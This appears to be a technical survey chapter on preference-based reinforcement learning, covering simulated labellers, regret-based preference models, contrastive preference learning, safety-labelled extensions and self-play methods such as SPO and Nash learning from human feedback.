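### Sampling from what the agent still believes possible

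In principle, a good enough estimate of uncertainty would make an explicit bonus unnecessary. *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) keeps a posterior, a probability distribution over possible rewards and over how the environment responds to actions. In each round, the algorithm draws two samples from the posterior, calculates the best policy for each, runs both policies, and updates the posterior with a person's comparison of the results. The two policies tend to differ while the posterior is wide and become more alike as evidence accumulates.

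*Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) adapts this idea to finding the best final policy. Mistakes during training do not count, so the agent can use all its questions for exploration. It first narrows the posterior with a fixed set of earlier comparisons, accounting for how competent the rater was. The parameter β measures how consistently the rater chooses, and λ measures how well the rater knows the true reward. When β = 0, the answers are random and carry no information about the reward.

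They prove an upper limit on how far the final policy's expected return falls short of the best possible. Apart from constants and logarithms, the limit shrinks in proportion to

√(S² A H³ / K)

for S states, A actions, runs of H steps and K online comparisons. Quadrupling the comparisons halves it. A larger set of earlier comparisons from a competent rater reduces the limit much faster. The formula does not apply directly to a robot with continuous joint angles, because it requires a finite number of states and actions.

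Exact posteriors are hard to calculate, so the practical version approximates each sample by refitting the model to a random part of the data. It keeps each online comparison with probability 0.75 and each earlier one with probability 0.6, and randomly shifts its starting assumptions. The fits differ most where there is little evidence. Agnihotri and colleagues got better final policies than with the 2019 method on two small control problems, including the underpowered car from the early experiments. They also got higher-scoring images when they applied the method to an image generator. It is unclear whether random refitting would keep policies different on harder robot tasks, given how similar the reward models in Driss and colleagues' ensemble became.

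### Simulating an imperfect labeller

Most of these results come from scripted labellers that always choose the segment with the higher true return, however small the difference. *B-Pref* adds more realistic labellers, each with one of the following changes:

| Labeller | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Inconsistent | Chooses at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities |
| Mistaken | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
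| Skipping | Discards a pair if neither segment is good enough |
| Tying | Declares a tie if the two returns are close |
| Short-sighted | Gives more weight to the end of each segment |

The short-sighted labeller multiplies the weight of a reward by 0.9 for every step between it and the end of the segment, so the last ten steps of a 50-step segment carry about 65% of the weight. The limits for skips and ties grow as the agent improves. If the agent earns 400 on average in a 1,000-step run, a typical 50-step segment earns 20, and the labeller declares a tie when two segments differ by less than 2.

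Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and the older method on two walking robots and two robot-arm tasks. Both methods often performed poorly with the inconsistent and mistaken labellers. Ties and skipped pairs did little harm, and on Quadruped they led to better results than perfect labels. One possible reason is that a perfect labeller names a winner even when the difference is negligible, and the reward model is then trained to fit that choice. Treating every label as slightly uncertain, much as Christiano and colleagues did, helped only marginally.

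*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels can also undo the benefit of exploration. With 30% of labels reversed on Walker and Quadruped, performance dropped significantly when the agent switched from exploring to learning from comparisons. PEBBLE keeps the policy from the exploration phase but resets the network that predicts future rewards, which then learns from a reward model fitted to wrong labels. Cheng and colleagues reduced the drop by first training the reward model to predict the exploration reward, so that the agent could keep both the policy and the reward-predicting network when the comparisons began.

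Their method also filters out labels to which the reward model gives a very low probability. If the model's loss on every correct label is at most 0.1, it gives each one a probability of at least 90%. The opposite label then has a probability below 10% and a loss of at least 2.35, so a cut-off between 0.1 and 2.35 separates the two. The algorithm reverses the labels with the highest losses and discards the others above a cut-off that changes during training. A correct label may also have a high loss when the agent starts behaving in a new way, so Cheng and colleagues make the filter more tolerant early in training. With both changes, the method did better than PEBBLE and other methods when labels were noisy.

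*B-Pref* tests five types of imperfection one at a time, which isolates each effect but does not show how errors combine. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) applies all five to every question.

### From scripted answers to human ones

Perfect labels let researchers compare algorithms under identical conditions and check whether a method can recover a known reward. But imperfect labels, including people's, can produce better results. Human labels did better than scripted ones on the Ant robot in 2017, and labels that included ties did better than perfect labels on Quadruped.

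Studies that directly compare human and scripted labels reach different conclusions about how much the choice matters. *MENTOR* (2024) found that the two kinds of label differed on 10% to 20% of pairs, yet agents learned at similar speeds from either on a pushing task and a navigation task. It concludes that scripted labels can stand in for human ones. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) concludes the opposite, because one of the methods it tested did much worse with scripted labels than with human ones, while two others did about the same. Scripted labels can therefore change which method looks best, as well as how good each one looks.

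The pattern of human errors matters as much as their number. The mistaken labeller in *B-Pref* is as likely to get an obvious pair wrong as a close one, while *DAPPER* found no errors among participants' choices on clearly different pairs. Random reversals may therefore be too pessimistic a model of careful people. They are also easy to correct by asking again. If each answer is independently wrong 10% of the time, a majority of three is wrong 2.8% of the time. Asking again does not correct errors that people make consistently, such as mistaking a robot hand in front of the camera for a grasp. None of the five simulated labellers makes that kind of error.

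## Learning a policy without a reward model: contrastive preference learning

The scripted labellers in most of these experiments choose the segment with the higher partial return, and reward models fitted with the Bradley–Terry loss assume that people do the same. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argued that people instead judge how good the agent's decisions were. If so, comparisons contain direct information about the best policy, and an algorithm such as contrastive preference learning (CPL) can fit a policy to them without learning a reward first.

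### Summed rewards or good decisions

Knox and colleagues describe two clips of a car moving fast near a brick wall. In the first, the car is about to crash into the wall when the clip ends. In the second, the car starts on course for a crash but escapes with a scrape. Only the second clip contains a penalty, so the first has the higher partial return, although most people would probably prefer the second.

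The regret model accounts for what the agent could have achieved. It uses three quantities:

- V*(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent acts optimally from then on.
- Q*(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a and then acts optimally.
- A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s) is the optimal advantage. It is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one.

The regret of a segment is the negative sum of its optimal advantages:

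regret = −[ A*(s₀, a₀) + A*(s₁, a₁) + … ]

The probability that a person prefers segment A to segment B is then the logistic function of regret(B) − regret(A). When every action has a predictable outcome, the sum simplifies to

regret = V*(first state) − [ partial return + V*(last state) ]

Suppose a crash costs 100 and a scrape costs 5. The first car starts in a safe state worth 0, loses nothing during the clip, and ends in a state worth −100, so its regret is 100. The second car starts in a state worth −5, because a scrape is the best it can still achieve. It loses 5 and ends in a safe state worth 0, so its regret is 0. The regret model therefore predicts that people will choose the second clip, even though the first has the higher partial return (0 versus −5).

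The two models also differ when luck affects the outcome. A clip of someone buying a winning lottery ticket has a high partial return, but under the regret model buying the ticket is the same mistake whether it wins or loses. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, depending on their training and how the question is asked.

The regret model requires the person to know more, since they must foresee the crash to know that the first car is in trouble. *SP3O* (2026) argues that evaluators may be unable to estimate the advantage, and proposes an intermediate model that includes future value but assumes less knowledge of how the environment works. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) instead uses the bootstrapped return, which adds the value of a clip's last state to its partial return. In the car example, this gives −100 for the first clip and −5 for the second,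 so it also favours the escape. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the argument to unfinished text, which people judge partly by how they expect it to continue.

### What the answers can reveal

Knox and colleagues also asked which model would be more useful if people's answers followed it exactly. A model of comparisons is identifiable if unlimited answers about every possible pair of segments determine a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one. They proved that the regret model is identifiable, with or without random errors in the answers. Segments made up of optimal actions have zero regret, so they rank highest, and together they reveal every optimal action.

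The partial-return model is not identifiable in general, because rewards that favour different actions can produce the same preferences. Suppose a safe action earns 0, and a risky action wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability. The risky action is worth 0.5 on average, so it is the better choice. If the win were 9, the risky action would be worth −0.5, and the safe one would be better. Someone who always picks the higher partial return ranks a win above the safe action and the safe action above a loss in both cases. Someone who judges by regret prefers the risky action in the first case, even when it loses, and the safe action in the second.

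Random errors would help the partial-return model here, because how often each segment was chosen would show how much higher its return was. Even then, comparisons of equally long segments cannot determine a constant added to every reward, which matters when runs can end early. Comparisons of single steps also give no information about the discount factor, which can change the best policy.

### A test with human choices

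Knox and colleagues used a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid to test which model describes people better. Each step costs the van one or two dollars, depending on the road surface. The van earns 50 dollars for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk learned the rules and rewards by driving the van, then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of short paths. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

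On comparisons held out for testing, the average loss was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the partial-return model and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of roughly 57%, 54% and 50% for the choices people actually made. The regret model predicts choices better, but it leaves most of the variation in them unexplained. In a separate analysis, the values of a path's first and last states influenced choices even when the difference in partial return was held constant.

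Knox and colleagues then learned reward functions from the human comparisons. The regret model led to near-optimal policies more often than the partial-return model with sets of about 18 to 90 comparisons, and both models always did with about 180 or more. The researchers had chosen some of the pairs to help the partial-return model. Without those pairs, it led to policies that did worse than a random policy.

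All of this evidence comes from one map, where every move had a predictable outcome and people knew the exact rewards. Even so, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* cites the study as a reason to simulate human comparisons of complete runs instead of segments, because the two models agree on complete runs that start in the same state and have predictable outcomes.

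### Replacing the advantage with the policy

Learning a reward under the regret model is difficult because V* and Q* change whenever the reward changes. Knox and colleagues could approximate them only for rewards that were weighted sums of known features. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) avoided the problem by writing the advantage in terms of the policy.

They used maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which adds a bonus for varied actions to the reward. The policy maximizes the expected discounted sum of

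r(s, a) − α ln π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and the temperature α sets the size of the bonus. An earlier result by the researcher Brian Ziebart shows that the optimal policy then satisfies

π*(a | s) = exp( A*(s, a) / α )

Taking logarithms gives

A*(s, a) = α ln π*(a | s)

The advantage of an action is therefore a constant times the logarithm of the probability that the optimal policy gives it. Because this policy now divides its probability among several actions, even the best action usually has an advantage below zero.

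Substituting this into the regret model removes the advantage. Each segment gets a score

S = α [ ln π(a₀ | s₀) + γ ln π(a₁ | s₁) + γ² ln π(a₂ | s₂) + … ]

and the predicted preference is

P(A over B) = exp(S(A)) / [ exp(S(A)) + exp(S(B)) ]

Training minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss, with the policy's log-probabilities in place of the rewards.

Suppose two one-step segments start in the same state, the temperature is 1, and the policy takes the first action with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.25. The scores are ln 0.5 = −0.69 and ln 0.25 = −1.39, so the predicted preference for the first action is 1 / (1 + e^−0.69), or 0.67, which equals 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25). If people choose the first action 80% of the time, training changes the policy until the first action is four times as likely as the second.

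For longer segments with no discounting and a temperature of 1, the probabilities of the actions multiply. If the policy gives the two actions in segment A probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and those in segment B probabilities of 0.25 and 0.2, the products are 0.2 and 0.05. The predicted preference for A is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.05), or 0.8. For continuous actions such as joint torques, probability densities replace probabilities.

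Training needs only a fixed set of comparisons:

1. The policy network first learns to copy the recorded actions by behavioural cloning. This step is optional.
2. For each compared pair, the algorithm adds up the log-probabilities that the policy gives to the recorded actions in each segment.
3. It adjusts the network to lower the loss, which makes the actions in preferred segments more likely relative to those in rejected ones.

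The agent never acts in the environment during training, and the algorithm does not need to predict future rewards. The undetermined constant is no longer a problem, because if a constant were added to the log-probabilities, the probabilities would no longer sum to 1. Hejna and colleagues proved that the policy converges to the optimal one given unlimited comparisons from people who follow the regret model. Direct preference optimization, a method for language models, is the special case in which segments are one step long and start in the same state.

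*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) lists CPL among several methods that learn from fixed comparisons without a reward model, and distinguishes it by its use of regret.

### Results on simulated robot arms

Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six simulated robot-arm tasks from MetaWorld, such as opening a drawer and pressing a button. They trained a policy for each task until it succeeded about half the time, recorded 2,500 runs, and cut segments of 64 steps from them. They then labelled pairs of segments by regret, which they estimated using an expert policy with a 100% success rate. The labels therefore matched CPL's assumption that people choose between segments by regret.

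Each data set was either sparse or dense. The sparse sets contained 20,000 segments and 10,000 comparisons, so each segment appeared in one comparison. The dense sets contained 2,500 segments and a comparison of every possible pair, about 3.1 million in total. A person could not make that many comparisons. A complete ranking of the segments would supply them, but producing it would take at least 24,600 comparisons, even with perfectly consistent answers.

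The main baseline, P-IQL, fitted a reward model to the same labels and then trained a policy on the fixed data with implicit Q-learning, a standard offline reinforcement learning algorithm. Two other baselines used behaviour cloning. One copied all segments and then only the preferred ones, and the other copied the runs with the highest true reward. The researchers also trained a policy with PPO, using an additional 3.84 million steps in the environment.

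When the policies received the positions of the arm and objects directly, CPL beat the earlier methods on five of the six tasks with sparse comparisons, and did even better with dense ones. PPO did not consistently beat CPL, despite PPO's extra practice. CPL also consistently outperformed cloning the best runs, so it had learned more than which recorded runs to copy.

When the policies received camera images, CPL and P-IQL performed similarly on most tasks with sparse comparisons. With dense comparisons, CPL did better on four tasks and equally well on a fifth. Hejna and colleagues describe CPL with dense comparisons as better than the reinforcement learning methods on five of six tasks. All of these results use the best average score over a stretch of training, from three or four runs per task.

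CPL also trained faster than P-IQL, taking 10.2 hours on images with one graphics processor, compared with 16.5 hours. It trained 2.1 million parameters, compared with 9.6 million for P-IQL, because P-IQL also needs a reward model and two networks that predict future rewards.

In a test with 5,000 segments, CPL's performance rose with the number of comparisons per segment on every task but one. P-IQL benefited less and sometimes got worse, which Hejna and colleagues attribute to a reward model that no longer fitted all the labels.

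The tests with human comparisons used recorded data from two simulated walking robots. Each data set had only 100 or 500 comparisons, so the researchers first trained a network to predict which of two whole segments a person would prefer, then used it to label many more pairs for CPL. The table compares the results with those of P-IQL and of Preference Transformer, which learns a reward that can depend on earlier steps in the segment.

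| Recorded data | Human comparisons | P-IQL | Preference Transformer | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium and expert | 100 | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopper, replay | 500 | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |
| Walker, medium and expert | 100 | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walker, replay | 500 | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |

CPL was clearly best on one data set and clearly worst on another. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the poor result came from labels that did not follow the regret model, because a single person had produced them using rules planned in advance. This explanation is plausible, but it implies that CPL can fail when people's preferences don't fit that model. CPL also assumes that the person's discount factor is known, and training on long segments uses a lot of memory.

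### Actions that no comparison covers

With few comparisons, many policies can have the same loss. Hejna and colleagues give an example with one state and three actions. People compare only the first two actions and choose each equally often. A policy with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 fits these answers perfectly, but so does one with 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The second policy usually takes the action that nobody has judged, and on a robot this action could lead to states unlike any in the data.

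To discourage this, they multiply the rejected segment's score by a number λ between 0 and 1:

P(A over B) = exp(S(A)) / [ exp(S(A)) + exp(λ S(B)) ]

With λ = 0.5 and a temperature of 1, the average loss rises from 0.69 for both policies to 0.88 for the first and 1.43 for the second. Raising the probabilities of both compared actions by the same factor now lowers the loss, because the increase counts in full for the preferred action but only in part for the rejected one. The policy therefore stays closer to the recorded actions.

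This simple form of caution favours recorded actions over unrecorded ones without estimating whether the unrecorded ones are bad. By contrast, the pessimistic method of Zhu and colleagues could choose an action missing from the data if the comparisons had measured the features that made it good.

### Why reward models work anyway

If people judge by regret, methods that assume they judge by partial return model their choices incorrectly, yet those methods had successfully trained robots and game-playing agents. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation. A reward model fitted to choices based on regret approximates the optimal advantage, which the algorithm then uses as a reward.

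If the advantage is learned perfectly, this mistake does not change which policies are optimal. The best action in every state has an advantage of zero, and every other action has a negative advantage. The highest possible return from any state is therefore zero, and the agent achieves it by always taking the best action. The advantage can be easier to learn from than the true reward, because it shows immediately whether an action was good. In 100 small grid worlds, a standard algorithm learned faster from advantages fitted to 100,000 simulated comparisons than from the true reward. This account is consistent with the 2017 experiments, in which people's preference for Enduro clips that showed progress helped the agent.

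Problems arise when the learned advantage of the best action is not exactly zero. Suppose the true advantages around a four-step loop add up to −2, but the reward model adds 1 to each step, so each trip around the loop earns 2. Without discounting, an agent that maximizes total reward can then circle forever instead of finishing the task. If the loop's total is negative, the agent has a reason to end the run, even in a task where it should continue.

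Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 runs on 90 grid worlds, comparing agents that maximized the summed advantage with agents that took the action with the highest advantage. Their performance differed in 75 runs, and in 73 of these the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which agent would do better. Adding zero-reward steps after the end of an episode to the comparisons brought the learned values closer to zero but did not remove the error. Choosing the action with the highest advantage avoids the problem, since adding 1 to every action's advantage does not change which is highest. CPL avoids it too, because it never adds up the learned advantages as rewards.

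### Getting people to judge by regret

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change how people answer instead of changing the algorithm to fit people. They used the delivery game again and compared three approaches with control groups.

Showing people the partial return or the regret of each path moved their choices towards that quantity, in experiments with about 40 people per group. This requires knowing the true reward, so it is impractical for collecting labels. Training people to calculate one of the two quantities also moved their choices towards it, with 10 people per group. The comparisons from people trained to use partial return matched the partial-return model more closely, but they still left the reward underdetermined and produced relatively poor reward functions.

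The researchers then trained people on the delivery game and asked them for comparisons in a spaceship game. Training in partial return carried over to the new game, but training in regret made no significant difference. People trained in regret reported more trouble concentrating, and the researchers suspect that calculating regret had tired them. Regret training also had less room to improve the fit, because the regret model already fitted untrained people's choices better than the partial-return model fitted the choices of people trained in partial return.

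The easiest approach was to replace the question "Which path do you prefer?" with a different one. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" caused a small but significant shift towards partial return, while "Which path reflects better decision-making?" caused no significant shift towards regret. In a version of the game with random outcomes, a question meant to make people consider expected returns moved them towards regret instead. Each group had only nine or ten people, so these results show that wording can matter, but not which wording is best for another task. They give some support to CPL's assumption, since people's answers were closer to regret without any instruction.

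### Weighting whole segments

A comparison constrains only a segment's total score, not each step's contribution. Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) argue in *PAWS* that this makes the scores of single steps unreliable. A learned reward or advantage can rank whole segments correctly but still mislead an algorithm that uses it to judge individual actions. CPL has no separate scoring network, but its loss also depends only on sums over segments, so it does not directly identify which action made a segment better.

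PAWS uses whole segments throughout:

1. It fits an advantage function to the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss.
2. It adds up the learned advantages in each segment and gives the segment a weight of exp(total / λ).
3. It trains the policy by behavioural cloning, with every action in a segment receiving that segment's weight.

Here λ controls how strongly the best segments dominate. PAWS sets λ using the effective sample size, which is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. A hundred equally weighted segments have an effective sample size of 100, but if one segment has all the weight, the effective sample size is 1. On the robot-arm tasks, the researchers set the effective sample size to 10% of the data. Like CPL, PAWS needs no reinforcement learning, but it needs a second network for the advantage.

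The table gives average success rates on ten MetaWorld tasks, with ten training runs per task. An expert policy's action probabilities determined the labels, so the labels again matched CPL's assumption.

| Method | 50 comparisons | 500 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 46% | 57% |
| CPL | 43% | 68% |
| P-IQL | 49% | 71% |
| Preference Transformer | 50% | 74% |
| PAWS | 51% | 78% |
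| PAWS with weights for single steps | 40% | 67% |

With 50 comparisons, CPL performed worse than cloning, which ignores the comparisons. Its earlier success had depended on at least 10,000 comparisons per task. The last row supports the argument about single steps, because the only change was to weight each action by its own advantage. In another test, Taranovic and colleagues trained the advantage function on 64-step segments and then weighted shorter pieces. The success rate fell from 78% with 64-step pieces to 64% with 8-step pieces.

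They also had ten people who were not authors each make 50 comparisons on each of two tasks. On opening a door, the simpler version of PAWS succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 74% for cloning and 56% for CPL. On pressing a button, it succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 45% for cloning and 48% for CPL.

The data favours PAWS because the researchers recorded four policies of different skill, so most segments were consistently good or consistently bad. If a segment contains both good and bad actions, PAWS copies them all with the same weight. Taranovic and colleagues expect single-step weights to work better when mistakes are scattered randomly. The results therefore show that whole-segment weights suit recordings from operators of different skill, but not that they are always better.

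### Adding safety labels

A person may prefer a segment of fast driving to a slow one even though the fast car nearly hits a pedestrian. A label that records only which segment is better does not show whether speed or safety decided the choice. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) extends CPL by adding labels for whether each segment is safe. Its method, PreSa, learns from both kinds of label without fitting a reward model or a model of safety costs.

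PreSa first trains a reference policy by cloning. It scores each segment by how much more likely the segment's actions are under the new policy than under the reference policy, then subtracts the average score of all segments. It applies the logistic function to the result to predict the probability that the segment is safe. For example, a segment that scores 1 above average has a 73% predicted chance of being safe. Training should therefore make safe segments more likely under the new policy and unsafe ones less likely.

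The policy minimizes the CPL loss on the condition that the average probability given to the correct safety label is at least δ, a threshold chosen in advance. To enforce this, PreSa adds a penalty to the loss:

loss = CPL loss + ν (δ − average probability of the correct safety label)

The algorithm raises the multiplier ν when the average is below δ and lowers it when the average is above, so safety gets more weight when the policy falls short. On a simulated drone task, raising δ from 0.55 to 0.95 reduced the cost of safety violations from 2.21 to 0.72 and the reward from 0.60 to 0.54. The condition applies to an average over recorded segments, so it does not guarantee that each run of the new policy will be safe.

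Gong and colleagues tested PreSa in three simulators with 10,000 labelled pairs per task. They labelled the comparisons by summed reward instead of regret because, they argued, both lead to the same optimal policy when rewards are frequent. On their scale, a cost below 1 counts as safe. PreSa was the only one of the four methods trained on such labels whose average cost was below 1 in all three simulators, although it was unsafe on three of the 17 tasks reported in detail. Its policies were safer but earned less reward. In one simulator, PreSa had an average reward of 0.28 and a cost of 0.29, compared with 0.53 and 1.71 for a method that learned separate reward and cost models.

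In a smaller test, people labelled simulated driving at an intersection and during a U-turn. Human evaluators then judged the trained policies without knowing which method produced them. They rated 85% of PreSa's runs as safe, compared with 77% for CPL trained on overall preferences that accounted for both driving and safety. With about 60 runs per method, the difference is five runs, too few to establish that separate safety labels are better than one overall judgement.

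## Preferences that form cycles: self-play preference optimization

Contrastive preference learning drops the reward model but still gives every segment a single score, so it always ranks them. People's pooled judgements may not fit any ranking, because a majority can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) introduced self-play preference optimization (SPO), which learns from such cycles by having a policy compete with itself.

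### Why no reward fits a cycle

To represent this cycle, a reward function would need r(A) > r(B) and r(B) > r(C), which imply r(A) > r(C). But the cycle also requires r(C) > r(A). The same contradiction rules out partial return, regret and any other single score. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) also proved the converse, that some reward function can represent majority preferences if they contain no cycle.

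A group can produce a cycle even if each member is consistent. Suppose three people rank three clips of a walking robot:

| Person | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two scores equals the log-odds of the choice, which is ln 2, or 0.69, for a two-to-one majority. The scores would therefore have to satisfy

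s(A) − s(B) = 0.69

s(B) − s(C) = 0.69

s(C) − s(A) = 0.69

The left sides add up to 0 and the right sides to 2.08, so no scores satisfy all the equations. Training finds the scores with the lowest loss, and these are equal because each clip wins half of its comparisons overall. The model then predicts 50% for every pair, although the true figure is 67%. If a single person always chose A over B, B over C and C over A, the model would still predict 50% for each pair, and more data would not change this.

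Bradley–Terry scores can also mislead when preferences don't form a cycle. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, describes a case in which people choose A over B and A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time. A beats both alternatives, but if all pairs are compared equally often, B wins 64% of its comparisons and A only 60%. The Bradley–Terry model then ranks B first because it orders the options by their overall share of wins. Xing suggests that such patterns arise when some differences are harder to notice than others.

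### The minimax winner

In a cycle, every fixed choice loses to some other choice, but a random mixture need not. The minimax winner is a policy, often a mixture of several behaviours, that no other policy beats more than half the time:

π* = arg max over π of [ min over π′ of P(π over π′) ]

P(π over π′) is the probability that people prefer a run of π to a run of π′. A minimax winner always exists if mixtures are allowed. For the three clips, it picks each with probability 1/3. An opponent that always picks A ties with A (50%), beats B 67% of the time and beats C 33% of the time, which averages 50%. If one option beats every other, the minimax winner always picks that option.

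Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) argue in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that such mixtures reflect the diversity of human preferences better than a reward model does. In their example, three groups of nearly equal size have preferences that form a cycle. A policy trained on a reward model picks only one option, and a tiny change in the groups' sizes makes it switch to another. The mixture still gives each option a probability close to one third after such a change.

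The argument is weaker when the groups differ in size. Suppose 50% of people prefer B to C, 30% prefer C to A, 20% prefer A to B, and each group is indifferent about the other two pairs. Using a formula that Swamy and colleagues give for such groups, the minimax winner is a mixture of 50% A, 30% B and 20% C. A gets the largest share even though half of the population has no opinion about it and more people rank it below C than above B. No option is preferred to this mixture on average, but the mixture doesn't represent people in proportion to their numbers.

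Munos and colleagues also point out that winning comparisons is a different goal from earning a high average reward. Suppose a safe policy always earns 3, and a risky one earns 10 in 40% of runs and nothing in the rest. The risky policy has the higher average, 4, but under the Bradley–Terry model it wins only 43% of comparisons with the safe one. The safe policy is the minimax winner if these are the only two policies available.

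### One policy playing itself

The usual way to find a minimax winner is to train two policies against each other, which is often unstable and requires memory for both. SPO trains one:

1. The policy produces a new trajectory.
2. A labeller compares it with every trajectory in a queue of the policy's recent runs. The queue usually holds between 10 and 100.
3. The trajectory's reward is the share of these comparisons that it wins, divided equally among its steps.
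4. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy, and the new trajectory replaces the oldest one in the queue.

Suppose people always prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and the policy currently picks them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. Counting ties as half a win, A wins 55% of its comparisons, B 35% and C 60%. The policy therefore shifts towards C. As C becomes more common, B wins more often, because B beats C. The three win rates are equal only when the policy picks each option a third of the time.

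A second policy is unnecessary because the game is symmetric. If one policy wins 60% of the time, its opponent wins 40%, and swapping the two swaps these numbers. Two policies that start out identical and use the same learning algorithm face the same opponent, get the same rewards and make the same update. They therefore stay identical throughout training, so the algorithm needs to keep only one. This does not work for rank-game or GAIL, whose two networks have different roles.

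Swamy and colleagues proved that the average of all the policies during training approaches the minimax winner. With H steps per run, |A| possible actions and T updates, the remaining error is at most

8H √(ln |A| / T)

on a scale where a certain win counts as 1 and a certain loss as −1. For a single choice among three options, this means that after 10,000 updates no opponent beats the average policy more than about 52% of the time. With 1,000 steps per run, the limit is 1,000 times larger and says nothing useful, and it would take a million times as many updates to compensate. The guarantee also applies to the average policy, while the current one may keep moving around the cycle.

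### Tests on simulated tasks

Swamy and colleagues compared SPO with a reward model that they refitted throughout training, using the same reinforcement learning algorithm for both. Scripted labellers made all the comparisons, judging whole runs instead of short segments.

The first experiment tested a choice among three options with cyclic preferences, for which the minimax winner could be calculated exactly. Over 50 million steps, SPO's average choices matched the minimax winner almost perfectly for several sizes of the three groups. The reward model usually led to a policy that always picked the same option. Updating the reward model more often might have helped in theory, but it made training unstable.

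The other cyclic task used Ant, the four-legged robot. A run tended to lose to runs that ended up to 45 degrees further round the starting point. Runs that ended further from the start also did better, up to a distance of 10. No direction is best under this rule, so a good mixture should cover all directions equally. In all ten training runs, the robot's final position moved around a circle with a radius of about 10 over tens of millions of steps. At any one time, though, the robot favoured a particular direction, so only the average over training resembled the minimax winner.

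The remaining tests used standard simulated control tasks. When the labeller always preferred the run with the higher true reward, SPO learned at least as efficiently as the reward-model method, even though this case suits a reward model perfectly. When the researchers randomly reversed some of the labels, SPO did about as well on some tasks and noticeably worse on others. A reward model averages over many noisy labels, while SPO uses each label directly.

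In the history-dependent test, the labeller preferred runs with as much total reward as possible, but no more than a fixed limit in the last quarter. A robot that earns reward at a steady rate can collect at most four times the limit. To collect more, it has to earn reward faster early on and then slow down. SPO consistently exceeded four times the limit, while the reward-model method often did not. The reward model scored each step separately, so it could not account for when the reward was earned. This preference contains no cycle, and a model that scored whole runs could represent it. The result therefore supports judging complete runs, but does not show that a game is necessary.

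### Nash learning in language models

Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed a similar method for language models, called Nash learning from human feedback, at about the same time. It is named after the Nash equilibrium, a state of a game in which no player can gain by being the only one to change strategy. When both players use the minimax winner, they are in such an equilibrium.

The method replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two answers and predicts how likely a person is to prefer one of them. The language model then trains by reinforcement learning to win these comparisons. Its opponent is a blend of its current and original versions, and a penalty limits its drift from the original. Munos and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting, the final policy converges to the equilibrium of this penalized game. Developers therefore don't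 have to store and average earlier policies, which would be impractical for large models.

*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) extends the idea by having the players move in sequence, and *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies self-play to image generators.

Direct Nash Optimization, which Rosset and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaces reinforcement learning with a simpler update. In its practical version, the model generates several answers to each prompt, and a stronger model rates them along with an answer it generated itself. The algorithm pairs answers whose ratings clearly differ, trains the model on these pairs with direct preference optimization, and repeats the process with new answers.

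In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) rebuilt this method and tested it on two small models. They measured how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers to those of GPT-4o, adjusting for length. After three rounds, the win rate rose from 31.7% to 45.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 6.8% to 18.4% for Mistral 7B. Each result comes from a single run, and GPT-4o was both the teacher and the judge, which probably inflates the gains. With open models as teachers, the gains were 62% and 82% as large.

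The improvement can't come from handling cycles, because the teacher gives each answer a numerical rating, and ratings, like rewards, always produce an order. In separate experiments, the win rate fell by 6 to 10 percentage points when training left out the teacher's own answers, left out pairs from earlier rounds, or used only pairs in which the teacher's answer won. Varying the number of answers the model generated per prompt from one to seven changed the win rate by at most 2.1 points. The method's success is therefore better evidence for the value of fresh comparisons and a strong teacher than for the value of the game.

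### How common cycles are

When three people rank three answers at random, the chance of a majority cycle is 5.6%. Liu and colleagues proved that the chance of at least one cycle approaches 100% as the number of answers grows, even when some answers are more popular than others. They also proved that it becomes increasingly unlikely that one answer beats all the rest. Both results assume that people's rankings are independent random draws from the same distribution, whereas real opinions often have more structure.

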